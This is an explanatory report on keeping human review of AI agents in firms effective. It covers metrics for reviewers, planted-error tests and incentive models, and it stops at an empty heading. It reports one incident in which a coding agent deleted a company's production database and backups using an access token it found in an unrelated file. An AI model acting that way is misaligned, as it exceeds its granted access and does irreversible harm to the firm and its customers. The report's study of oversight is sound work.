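# Which organisational practices keep human oversight of AI agents real inside firms

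## What separates real human review of AI agents from nominal review

Human review of AI agents means that a person checks, approves, corrects or stops what an agent does on a firm's behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software, such as paying an invoice, changing a customer's record or rewriting a program. This definition excludes chatbots that only return text and models that only return a credit score. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent, the developer is the one that built it, and the reviewer is the person the deployer assigns to check the agent's work.

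Many deployers rely heavily on human reviewers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, most commonly in finance, technology and corporate services. Of these systems, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures are the builders' own reports from 2025, and they show only that a person was involved, not how many errors that person caught.

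### How reviewing an agent differs from checking an answer

A bank clerk who receives a credit score has one number to accept or reject, and no money moves until the clerk decides. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan and adapt across long sequences of actions, with limited or intermittent human oversight. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so a small early misreading can affect many later actions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this action amplification. An error that would have been a wrong sentence from a chatbot becomes altered data, changed permissions or an irreversible process.

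In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company that serves car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, where firms test changes before they reach customers. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's infrastructure provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later.

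The agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Reading its log afterwards would not have prevented this, and someone watching live would have had to react very quickly to stop it. Reliable prevention in a case like this depends on whether the agent has to wait for a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five roles that a person can take towards an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer would usually learn of such a deletion too late to stop it. An approver could prevent it, provided the software holds the action until the approval comes.

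Stop buttons and rollbacks are the usual fallback, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out a weakness in each. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified the triggering event in advance. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once a payment has gone to a fraudster. Making the agent wait for a person avoids both problems, but firms use agents so that work can proceed without people. A deployer therefore always has some reason to make review quicker and less thorough.

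### Real and nominal review

In real review, the reviewer has the information, time, skill, authority and motive to find and stop errors, and does so at a measurable rate. Nominal review leaves a record of approval but would let most errors through. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly describe "fictional human oversight".

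Real and nominal review are hard to tell apart from outside a firm because both produce the same paperwork. If a reviewer approves nearly everything unchanged, the agent may be very good or the reviewer may not be checking its work, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. The test of effective oversight is the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". The definition followed a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars, and was partly a response to laws that now require human oversight, such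 as the EU's AI Act.

Gaube and colleagues use "deliberate" in that definition to mean that a firm has to appoint people to the role, train them and give them a place in the organisation; having somebody near a screen is not enough. They judge oversight by the harm it avoids, so a complete file of approvals does not by itself show that oversight works. Their definition covers developers who watch a system for weeks and then retrain it, and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts, as well as people who review single pieces of work. A person who approves an agent's actions one by one is doing what they call error detection, which means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it.

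### An agent that prepares supplier payments

Suppose a company's agent prepares 1,000 supplier payments a week, and 20 of them are wrong. Some duplicate earlier payments, some are for the wrong amount, and one or two would go to a bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier. One finance employee must approve every payment before it goes out. If she approves them all without checking, her review is nominal, even though 98% of her decisions are correct and the log contains a human decision for every payment. If checking were her whole job, a 40-hour week would give her 2.4 minutes per payment.

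The numbers are invented, but firms can already set up a similar job. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that reads supplier invoices from a mailbox and drafts entries for the accounts, but doesn't prepare payments. It can handle up to 500 invoices a day, and a person called the agent supervisor reviews the drafts. The agent stops for human input when it is uncertain, and Microsoft makes human approval mandatory for high-risk actions such as adding a new supplier. For the details of an ordinary invoice, the supervisor's role depends on the firm's settings and on the agent's confidence in its suggestions. Mistakes made with high confidence are therefore the most likely to get past the supervisor. The agent also doesn't detect anomalies or match invoices to purchase orders, both of which a careful human checker would want done.

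People assigned to check payments can miss even enormous errors when no AI is involved. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it had meant to send $280. Estrada (2025), citing the *Financial Times* in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, reports that one employee missed the error, and so did a second whose task was to check the transaction. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the payment 90 minutes after it had posted. Citi said that its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. The second employee's check was nominal, at least for this payment, and the public account doesn't explain why.

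### The five conditions, and how review fails without them

Any of the five conditions could be the explanation. Kasneci and Kasneci give almost the same list (time, expertise, evidence, authority, incentives). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, gives an indicator for most of these conditions so that a firm can check whether they hold.

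Information means that, when she decides, the reviewer has the evidence that would expose an error. For a payment, she needs the purchase order and the supplier's previous bank details, not just the agent's summary. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a laboratory. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. In some tasks, the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault, which participants readily identified. In others, the code was wrong but the checks passed. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 silent faults, although the researchers had told them at the start that a pass did not guarantee correct code. The comparison is imperfect because a failed check also stopped participants from handing in the task, which forced them to act, but the same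 people did much worse without the warning.

Professionals have a similar problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use agents at work, 12 of them at a single large technology company. Few watched the agent while it ran. When the developers reviewed its output, they relied heavily on the plan it had written beforehand, as if a sensible plan proved that the agent had followed it. The finance employee would make the same mistake if she read "matched to invoice, amount confirmed" beside a payment and accepted the note instead of checking the invoice.

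In the laboratory study, participants who rated their programming skill higher also fixed more of the silent faults. Self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7%, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction is as expected. Surprisingly, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the standard in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the reviewer should be able to do the task unaided and should practise doing so.

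Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the fault, so the gap doesn't show how many more errors a firm would catch with each additional minute of review. Their preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users point more clearly to rushing as the cause. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." In a firm, the agent itself can create the rush. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce work faster than people can review it, and notes that this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises that when a decision allows less time than a competent reviewer needs, the firm should confine the agent within limits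 set beforehand instead of putting the action in an approval queue.

Authority is the power to refuse, change or halt what the agent does. As PocketOS's founder, Crane had the right to refuse the deletion, but the token let the agent act without asking him. Economists would say he had formal but not real authority over the decision. More often, the reviewer has less power than the job needs. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who worked with an agent that another team had set up and who had no say over which model it ran on. Such a person can reject bad work but can't fix whatever keeps producing it. Likewise, the finance employee may be able to reject one payment but not pause the whole run when she sees the same mistake for the fifth time. *LAAF* adds that a formal right to override depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of using it.

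Reviewers also need a motive to check, because they can have everything else and still not do it. Several people in the preliminary interviews knew they were letting things through. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness. Another said they would not use the AI's output directly for important tasks but took less care when little was at stake. These were students and professionals talking about their own work, not employees whom a firm had assigned to review, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that assigned reviewers behave the same way. The finance employee, for example, hears from suppliers when a payment is late, but nobody may ever hear about a duplicate payment she stops.

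None of these cases isolates its condition perfectly, and in practice the conditions overlap. A reviewer short of time, for example, will also look at less information. A firm can't establish whether review is real by asking the reviewer. In 79% of the cases where laboratory participants missed a silent fault, they had rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm needs an outside measure, such as the detection rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches.

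### Three traits of firms that might matter

The conditions describe one reviewer's situation, which the firm creates. Three broad traits of firms could plausibly affect that situation, and researchers were studying all three long before AI agents.

Structured management practices are regular routines for monitoring performance, setting targets, fixing problems and managing staff, and researchers score them by surveying firms. A company that already counts its faults every week and looks for their causes could do the same with an agent's errors, and would be quicker to notice a reviewer who had not rejected anything for a month. The routines could also do harm if managers' target is the number of payments cleared.

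Decentralisation is the extent to which local managers and staff can make decisions without approval from headquarters. It can give authority to the people who have the relevant information. For example, the person who knows that a supplier has just changed banks often works in a local office, and can use that knowledge to stop a payment only if they have the authority to do so. But local freedom also lets a busy manager approve payments without properly checking them.

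Codetermination gives employees the legal right to take part in company decisions, through seats on the board or through works councils. A works council is elected by a workplace's employees and has rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. It might bargain for enough review time, or for protection for an employee who holds up a payment run and turns out to be wrong. But it might object if management wants to test individual reviewers, because such tests also monitor staff.

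These are reasons to investigate, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Firm surveys measure management practices, decentralisation and employee representation well, but they rarely record how many of an agent's errors reviewers stopped. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe research on review as mostly conceptual or confined to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little on how people oversee AI in real workplaces. The laboratory study of silent faults did not involve an employer. Much of the argument about firms therefore has to combine two bodies of research that developed separately. A finding that well-managed firms adopt new software sooner, or have fewer accidents, is evidence about adoption or accidents. Applying it to the finance employee and her 20 wrong payments requires a further inference, which may be wrong even where the survey is right.

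## How to measure whether review works

The override rate, the share of payments that a reviewer rejects or changes, is the easiest measure of review to collect because the approval software already logs each override. But it can be badly misleading. Suppose two employees, Anna and Ben, each review the 1,000 supplier payments from the earlier example, 20 of which are errors. Anna rejects 10 of the bad payments and 29 good ones, while Ben rejects 2 bad payments and 37 good ones. Both have an override rate of 3.9%, although Anna stops five times as many errors. Picking 39 payments at random would stop about 0.8 errors on average, so Ben does only slightly better than chance.

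Precision is the share of a reviewer's rejections that were right. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of all errors that the reviewer caught. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer needs both to be high to score well.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Good payments rejected | Override rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct decisions |
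|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 of 20 | 29 | 3.9% | 26% | 50% | 0.34 | 96.1% |
| Ben | 2 of 20 | 37 | 3.9% | 5% | 10% | 0.07 | 94.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 98.0% |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 0.04 | 2.0% |

Ranking reviewers by correct decisions would put the person who never checks anything at the top. F1 avoids that mistake, but it treats a wrongly rejected payment and a missed error as equally bad, even though the rejection may take only a phone call to fix and the missed error may send money to a fraudster.

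The one good use of the override rate is to calculate the largest share of errors a reviewer could be catching. She can't catch more errors than she rejects items, so that share is at most the override rate divided by the agent's error rate. If 2% of payments are wrong and she rejects 0.5%, she catches at most a quarter of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a similar comparison, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. The comparison would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but not Ben, or anyone who rejects a few payments at random each week to look busy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and asks firms to read individual cases alongside the numbers.

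An override rate depends on what the firm counts, even when it is reported honestly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes several counting mistakes. A firm that drops rejected or timed-out proposals from the total makes the agent look better than it is. A firm that pools routine actions with risky ones can see a steady average while the two rates move in opposite directions. And a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting it, has an approval rate of 100% even though the agent would have repeated a serious mistake if left alone. Jarmak therefore counts unmodified approvals separately, and treats a rise in them as a bad sign if reversals of approved work are rising too.

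### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

Anna could raise her detection rate by getting better at telling wrong payments from right ones, or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, measures these separately. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight: a reviewer gathers cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to step in. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the formulas:

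d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the detection rate, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve; for example, z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is about −1.88. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from good work, and it is zero for a reviewer who guesses. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting.

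Anna has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.88 and a criterion (c) of 0.94, while Ben's values are 0.49 and 1.53. Ben is worse at recognising errors and also needs more evidence before he objects, but neither difference is visible in their override rates, which are identical. The two problems need different remedies, because low sensitivity suggests that a reviewer lacks information, skill or time, whereas a very high criterion may mean that objecting gets people into trouble.

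*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI system can change how much evidence people want before they decide, and that studies of AI assistance often miss this because they measure only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI.

There is no single correct level of readiness to object. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. Leaving aside any separate reward for correct decisions, the formula becomes:

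threshold = (share of good items ÷ share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose wrongly holding a payment costs €40 in delay and phone calls, and letting a wrong one through costs €1,000. The threshold is then 49 × 0.04, or about 2, so Anna should reject a payment when what she sees is at least twice as likely for a wrong payment as for a right one. Since only 2% of payments are wrong, this means rejecting any payment with more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Most of her rejections will be false alarms, as they should be at these prices. Her 29 false alarms cost €1,160, and her 10 catches save €10,000.

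A manager who set Anna a precision target would therefore make her worse at the job, and a minimum override rate would be no better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive AI advice and finds that a general tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but does harm when the person is more accurate.

False alarms also need a careful definition. If Anna doubts a payment and asks the purchasing manager about it before deciding, she hasn't wrongly rejected anything. If the firm logs her question as a false alarm, reviewers will soon ask fewer questions.

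### Time spent, time to discovery and harm

Review time is easy to record, and Kasneci and Kasneci include the average time per case among their indicators of whether oversight is fictional. Short times are the most informative. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each payment isn't checking it, because nobody can open an invoice and compare bank details that quickly. Long times are much weaker evidence of checking, because a reviewer can leave a payment open on the screen while doing something else.

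A log of the evidence a reviewer opened is less likely to give a false picture of checking by accident. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured checking this way with an AI model as the reviewer. The model received drafts of company financial figures and could look up the original entries one line at a time, while software counted the look-ups. When the stated error rate was 2%, three in four of these reviewers looked up nothing. The study doesn't show how people behave, but a firm could count opened invoices in the same way. Staff who knew about the count could open invoices without reading them.

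Reviewers can also make a sincere effort but run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the missed faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory study to participants running generic checks instead of producing evidence that would expose the particular defect. Counting checks would have counted these as effort. A more useful measure, cited in the same paper, is how much review is needed to reach a fixed level of reliability. Two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

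The time from an error to its discovery measures the whole firm's ability to catch errors more than one reviewer's. At Citigroup, for example, a third employee, not the assigned checker, discovered the $81 trillion error after 90 minutes. The average time also includes only errors that somebody eventually found. If the firm starts auditing last year's payments, it will find old errors and its average will get worse, so the simplest way to improve the figure is to stop looking for errors. Jarmak adds that firms must link late discoveries to the original approval, or the approval will stay on record as a success. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose measuring the share of seriously wrong outputs that people correct before anyone acts on them. That share measures a reviewer's job more directly, but it also leaves out errors that nobody finds.

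Harm avoided is the measure closest to Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight, but it is also the hardest to establish because it requires estimating what would have happened without the reviewer. Citigroup's third employee, for instance, saved the bank far less than $81 trillion if its other controls would have worked. A department that adds up the face value of every payment it stops can therefore greatly overstate its savings. The estimate should also subtract any harm that reviewers cause. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard, synergy, requires people and AI together to do better than either would alone, so mistaken interventions count against the reviewer.

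For payments, a firm could add up the money it paid wrongly and never recovered, plus the cost of paying legitimate bills late. One large fraud can outweigh hundreds of small duplicate payments, so this total is useful even when the detection rate looks good. But a quarter without fraud losses may only mean that nobody attempted fraud.

### Planted errors as a test

To calculate a detection rate, a firm needs to know how many errors its reviewers missed. It can estimate this by having a second person recheck a sample of approved items. Jarmak recommends doing this for automated monitors, sampling more heavily from the kinds of case where a monitor is likely to fail and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Rechecking a sample works poorly when errors are rare. Anna approved 961 payments, of which 10 were wrong. A colleague who thoroughly rechecked 100 of them at random would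 have about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the firm knows where they are. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, discussed artificial signals as a way to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now do this on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the security officer (screener) presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.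 The airport added threat images to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags, drew them from libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests to measure one screener's performance with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if the tests were hard enough for the average screener to miss more than one in ten. For scores that have consequences for an individual, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they used, 0.8 would take about 170 tests and 0.9 about 390.

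If a firm planted 20 errors a week among Anna's payments, it would have 100 results in five weeks but need more than four months to reach 390. The figures of 100 and 390 come from baggage screening, and payments could need more or fewer. Still, a firm that plants five errors a year learns almost nothing about any one reviewer. For short tests, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests adding half a catch to the number of errors caught and one error to the number planted, so someone who catches five out of five scores 92% instead of 100%.

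Buser and colleagues also found that screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study they cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Even so, this is much better evidence than anything available for AI agents, where planting errors is still mostly a recommendation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls for experiments on whether people detect planted errors and how their performance changes when they are tired or supervise several agents at once.

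Most airport screening systems record only hits and misses, not false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. A firm can measure false alarms in its live work, because somebody has to resolve each rejected payment anyway and can note whether the rejection was right.

### What makes a planted error realistic

A good planted payment contains the kind of mistake the agent itself makes. The firm could copy a genuine payment and change one detail, such as two digits of the bank account, but leave the purchase order and the supplier's record unchanged so that a careful reviewer can find the discrepancy. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) similarly used a language model to insert 36 errors into a paper that an AI agent had written, then gave expert reviewers an hour to find them. Because the reviewers described problems in their own words, it also needed rules for matching comments to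 errors, whereas a decision to approve or reject a payment is simpler to score.

Omissions are easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The study tested AI reviewers, but Anna has a similar problem, because a supplier the agent forgot to pay never appears in her queue. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A detection rate of 80% on planted errors is evidence about real errors only to the extent that the two are alike.

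Airports have struggled for years to make test images realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. If people learn to recognise the fakes, they may look for signs of a test instead of signs of a threat, and their scores will rise while real detection stays the same or falls. In a payments queue, reviewers might recognise a test because its invoice number is outside the usual sequence or because tests always arrive on Monday morning.

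### What planted errors cost

Planted errors can also contaminate live work. If Anna approves a planted payment, the money must not leave the bank. The payment therefore needs a mark, hidden from her, that tells the software to block it whatever she decides, and the accounts must exclude it. Jarmak similarly warns that a test of an approval system becomes an incident if a failed test can change the live system. For an agent that edits databases or deletes files, it is safer to test on a copy of the system.

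The harm to staff trust is harder to estimate. Screeners at the European airport knew that the system monitored them, and a firm can tell reviewers that tests exist without saying which items they are. Anna may accept a test that shows her what she missed but resent it if the result appears in her appraisal. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, and a firm could similarly tie pay to how well reviewers catch planted errors. In some countries, including Germany, the law limits how far an employer may monitor individuals.

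Managers have reasons to want good results too. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its screeners. Some airports had not submitted complete data on projected threats in any year from 2009 to 2014. TSA also sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. GAO reports that when an independent contractor ran its own tests, the results indicated that TSA's figures had probably overstated how well screeners did. GAO later told TSA to examine what might affect the "covertness and consistency" of tests run by its own airport officials, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. A finance department that plants errors in its own queue and grades itself has the same conflict of interest. Internal audit, or someone else who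 doesn't answer to the head of payments, should choose the errors and keep the results.

### What surveys of executives measure

Planted errors and rechecks happen inside individual firms, so a survey asking executives whether a human stays in the loop is a much easier way to compare hundreds of firms. But that question only measures whether the firm has a rule and the executive knows about it. Executives would answer yes whether their company relied on Anna to review payments, on Ben, or on the person who approves everything.

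Asking the people who build the agents, as Pan and colleagues did, gets closer to the system, but even they can be wrong about whether the rule works. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions her agent was not allowed to make, then found in an audit that some scripts skipped the approval step when a component was missing. The system could report that human approval existed while actions bypassed it. She writes that an approval step that cannot change what the agent does only records assent. Before the audit, she could have answered a survey honestly and still been wrong.

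Surveys of this kind are still useful for tracking how many firms have adopted a review rule. To learn whether oversight works, researchers would have to ask executives when their firm last tested its reviewers with known errors, how many the reviewers caught, how many good items they rejected and who ran the test. Many executives probably couldn't answer, and the share who couldn't would be worth publishing.

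## Why reviewers check less as agents make fewer errors

When an agent prepares a payment correctly, Anna's check of it changes nothing. If 10% of payments are wrong, about one check in ten gives her a chance to stop an error, but if 2% are wrong, only about one in fifty does. As the agent improves, each check is less likely to be useful, so a reviewer who weighs effort against reward will check less. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm has to pay more to keep people checking an AI system properly as the system becomes more reliable.

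Fatigue and loss of skill can also weaken review, but the paradox applies even to a reviewer who is alert, competent and rational.

### The price of attention

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) states the argument in general mathematical form. The AI gets an item wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the firm can't observe. In the simplest version, e is also her chance of catching an error if there is one, and her effort reduces her payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort reduces it by more than the last.

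Suppose the firm pays her R for every item that ends up correct. An item ends up wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and she misses it, so her expected gain per item is:

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort brings in Rp and costs e. She stops where the two are equal, at e = Rp.

| Agent's error rate | Pay per correct item | Detection rate | Missed errors per 1,000 items | Expected pay per 1,000 items |
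|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50% | 50 | 4,750 |
| 2% | 5 | 10% | 18 | 4,910 |
| 2% | 25 | 50% | 10 | 24,750 |

Pay is in arbitrary units, and half a unit would compensate the reviewer for giving one item her full attention. When the agent improves and the pay rate stays at 5, she earns slightly more for a fifth of the effort. To restore the 50% detection rate, the firm must raise the pay rate to 25. It then pays her 24,750 units for effort that 125 units would compensate. Colliard and Zhao find a similar free-riding effect in a 2025 model of AI at work. Better AI makes projects succeed more often even when the worker shirks, so the worker earns more.

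Yin and colleagues prove that this holds for any pay that rises in a straight line with accuracy, provided the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average pay. To keep effort above a given level, the firm must offer expected pay of at least C/p, where C depends on that level. Spot checks don't help. If the firm checks one payment in ten and pays Anna ten times as much for each correct one, she faces the same calculation, because 98% of the checked payments would have been right without her.

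The paradox can stop a firm from paying for review that is plainly worthwhile. Suppose each missed error costs the firm 1,000 units. At a 2% error rate, an unchecked payment loses the firm 20 units on average, and Anna could prevent that loss with attention worth half a unit. But the firm would have to spend 50 units per payment on accuracy pay to get that attention, so it does better to offer none and absorb the errors. In this example, accuracy pay is worth offering at a 10% error rate if a missed error costs more than 90 units, but at a 2% rate only if it costs more than 2,450.

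According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, firms may instead limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

### How general the result is

Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers any pay rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct items, such as a bonus that starts only above 99% accuracy. Under these rules, a risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay must be at least C × log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This minimum still grows without limit as p falls to zero, but much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

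The proof also requires a single rule, fixed in advance, to work at every error rate. A firm that knows its agent's error rate can do much better. Suppose the rate is 2% and the firm pays Anna about 41 units for each batch of 50 payments that has no errors left after her review. She would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would win the bonus about 60% of the time, costing the firm an average of roughly half a unit per payment reviewed instead of 24.75. This scheme has other problems. The firm has to confirm that all 50 payments were right, the batches must get longer as the agent improves, and a reviewer who realises she has missed one error has no reason to check the rest of the batch.

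Both theorems also assume that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine Anna 25 units for each missed error, it would create the same incentive without the huge pay bill. And a firm that already owes her a salary could make part of it depend on her accuracy at little extra cost. So the paradox is a serious problem for pay schemes that reward correct output, but it doesn't prove that good review of a reliable agent must be unaffordable.

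### Paying for planted errors

The cheaper solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. Suppose the firm plants errors in a share ρ of items and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. If she can't tell which errors are planted, her expected gain per item is ρbe − e²/2, so she chooses:

e = ρb

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the agent's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 10 units, effort is 0.5 whether the agent errs 10% of the time or 0.1%. The bonuses cost 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per item, or 250 units per 1,000 items, compared with 24,750 under accuracy pay. The firm also has to pay for making the planted errors and keeping them out of the live accounts.

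Using this formula unchanged for Anna's queue would be an expensive mistake. In the model, the reviewer earns the bonus by submitting the correct answer. If Anna could earn it just by pressing "reject", she could reject all 1,000 payments and collect every bonus without checking anything. The firm should therefore require her to identify what is wrong with each payment she rejects, and should deduct something for each good payment she rejects.

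The scheme also depends on Anna not recognising the planted errors. It weakens gradually as she gets better at spotting them. If she thinks an ordinary payment has a 4% chance of being a test, instead of 5%, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can spot every test before she starts checking, she has no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing AI mistakes that people have already corrected as tests, since these look exactly like the agent's real errors.

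The risk-neutral formula also overstates the effort of a reviewer for whom doubling a bonus less than doubles its value. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who put in only 25% to 75% of the effort that the firm expected, and the scheme still beat the alternatives. But all of their experiments simulate labelling data for statistical estimates, with reviewers who behave as the model assumes, so they show that the scheme is consistent without testing whether a finance team would respond to it.

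### When workers choose whether to delegate

Anna's firm decided that an agent would prepare the payments, but many software developers choose for themselves whether to write a piece of code, have an agent write it and check the result, or use the agent's code unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice.

The worker picks d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort spent checking what comes back. If w is the worker's chance of doing the task correctly, a is the AI's chance, and φ(s) is the chance of detecting an AI error, the task succeeds with probability:

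(1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

The terms cover the worker succeeding alone, the AI succeeding, and the worker catching an AI error and redoing the task correctly. For any given amount of checking, the chance of success and the worker's costs change linearly with d, the amount the worker delegates. The best choice is therefore to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in circumstances can make a worker switch from one to the other.

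In Huang and colleagues' illustrations, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker is right 75% of the time. Suppose the worker is poor at checking, but neither careless nor mistaken about the AI. If doing the task personally takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does slightly better that way than by delegating. If it takes 1.5, the worker delegates everything without checking and gains 0.1 units. The value of the work to the firm then falls from about 7.1 units to 4.9, because the firm loses more from a failed task than the worker does.

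A small improvement in checking skill can also cause a jump, but to a different outcome. For example, a faster worker, for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort, does everything by hand below a certain level of checking skill. Just above that level, the worker delegates everything and checks it, catching about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, so the improvement in checking skill leaves the firm slightly worse off. The firm gains only if the worker's skill improves further.

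The jumps depend on delegation being all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply as a worker delegates more, the worker delegates only part of the work and the change is more gradual. They also find that paying for visible checking makes delegation with checking more common, though staff can fake such checking.

In Huang and colleagues' illustration of the model, a reviewer like Anna, who can't choose to do the work by hand, may stop checking altogether. Even the first moments of checking are a burden, so a worker whose skill is too low doesn't start. This is bleaker than the formula e = Rp, under which effort shrinks with the error rate but never quite reaches zero. The skill needed to make checking worthwhile is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. If errors fall from 35% to 2%, a worker has to be 17.5 times as good at finding them before checking is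 worthwhile.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data on radiologists, to illustrate the model rather than test it. Working alone, one clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right. With AI help, the clinician got 15 right, and the average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. The AI alone got 14 right. It looks as if the clinician saved time while the institution got less accurate work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

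### What recruiters did with a better AI

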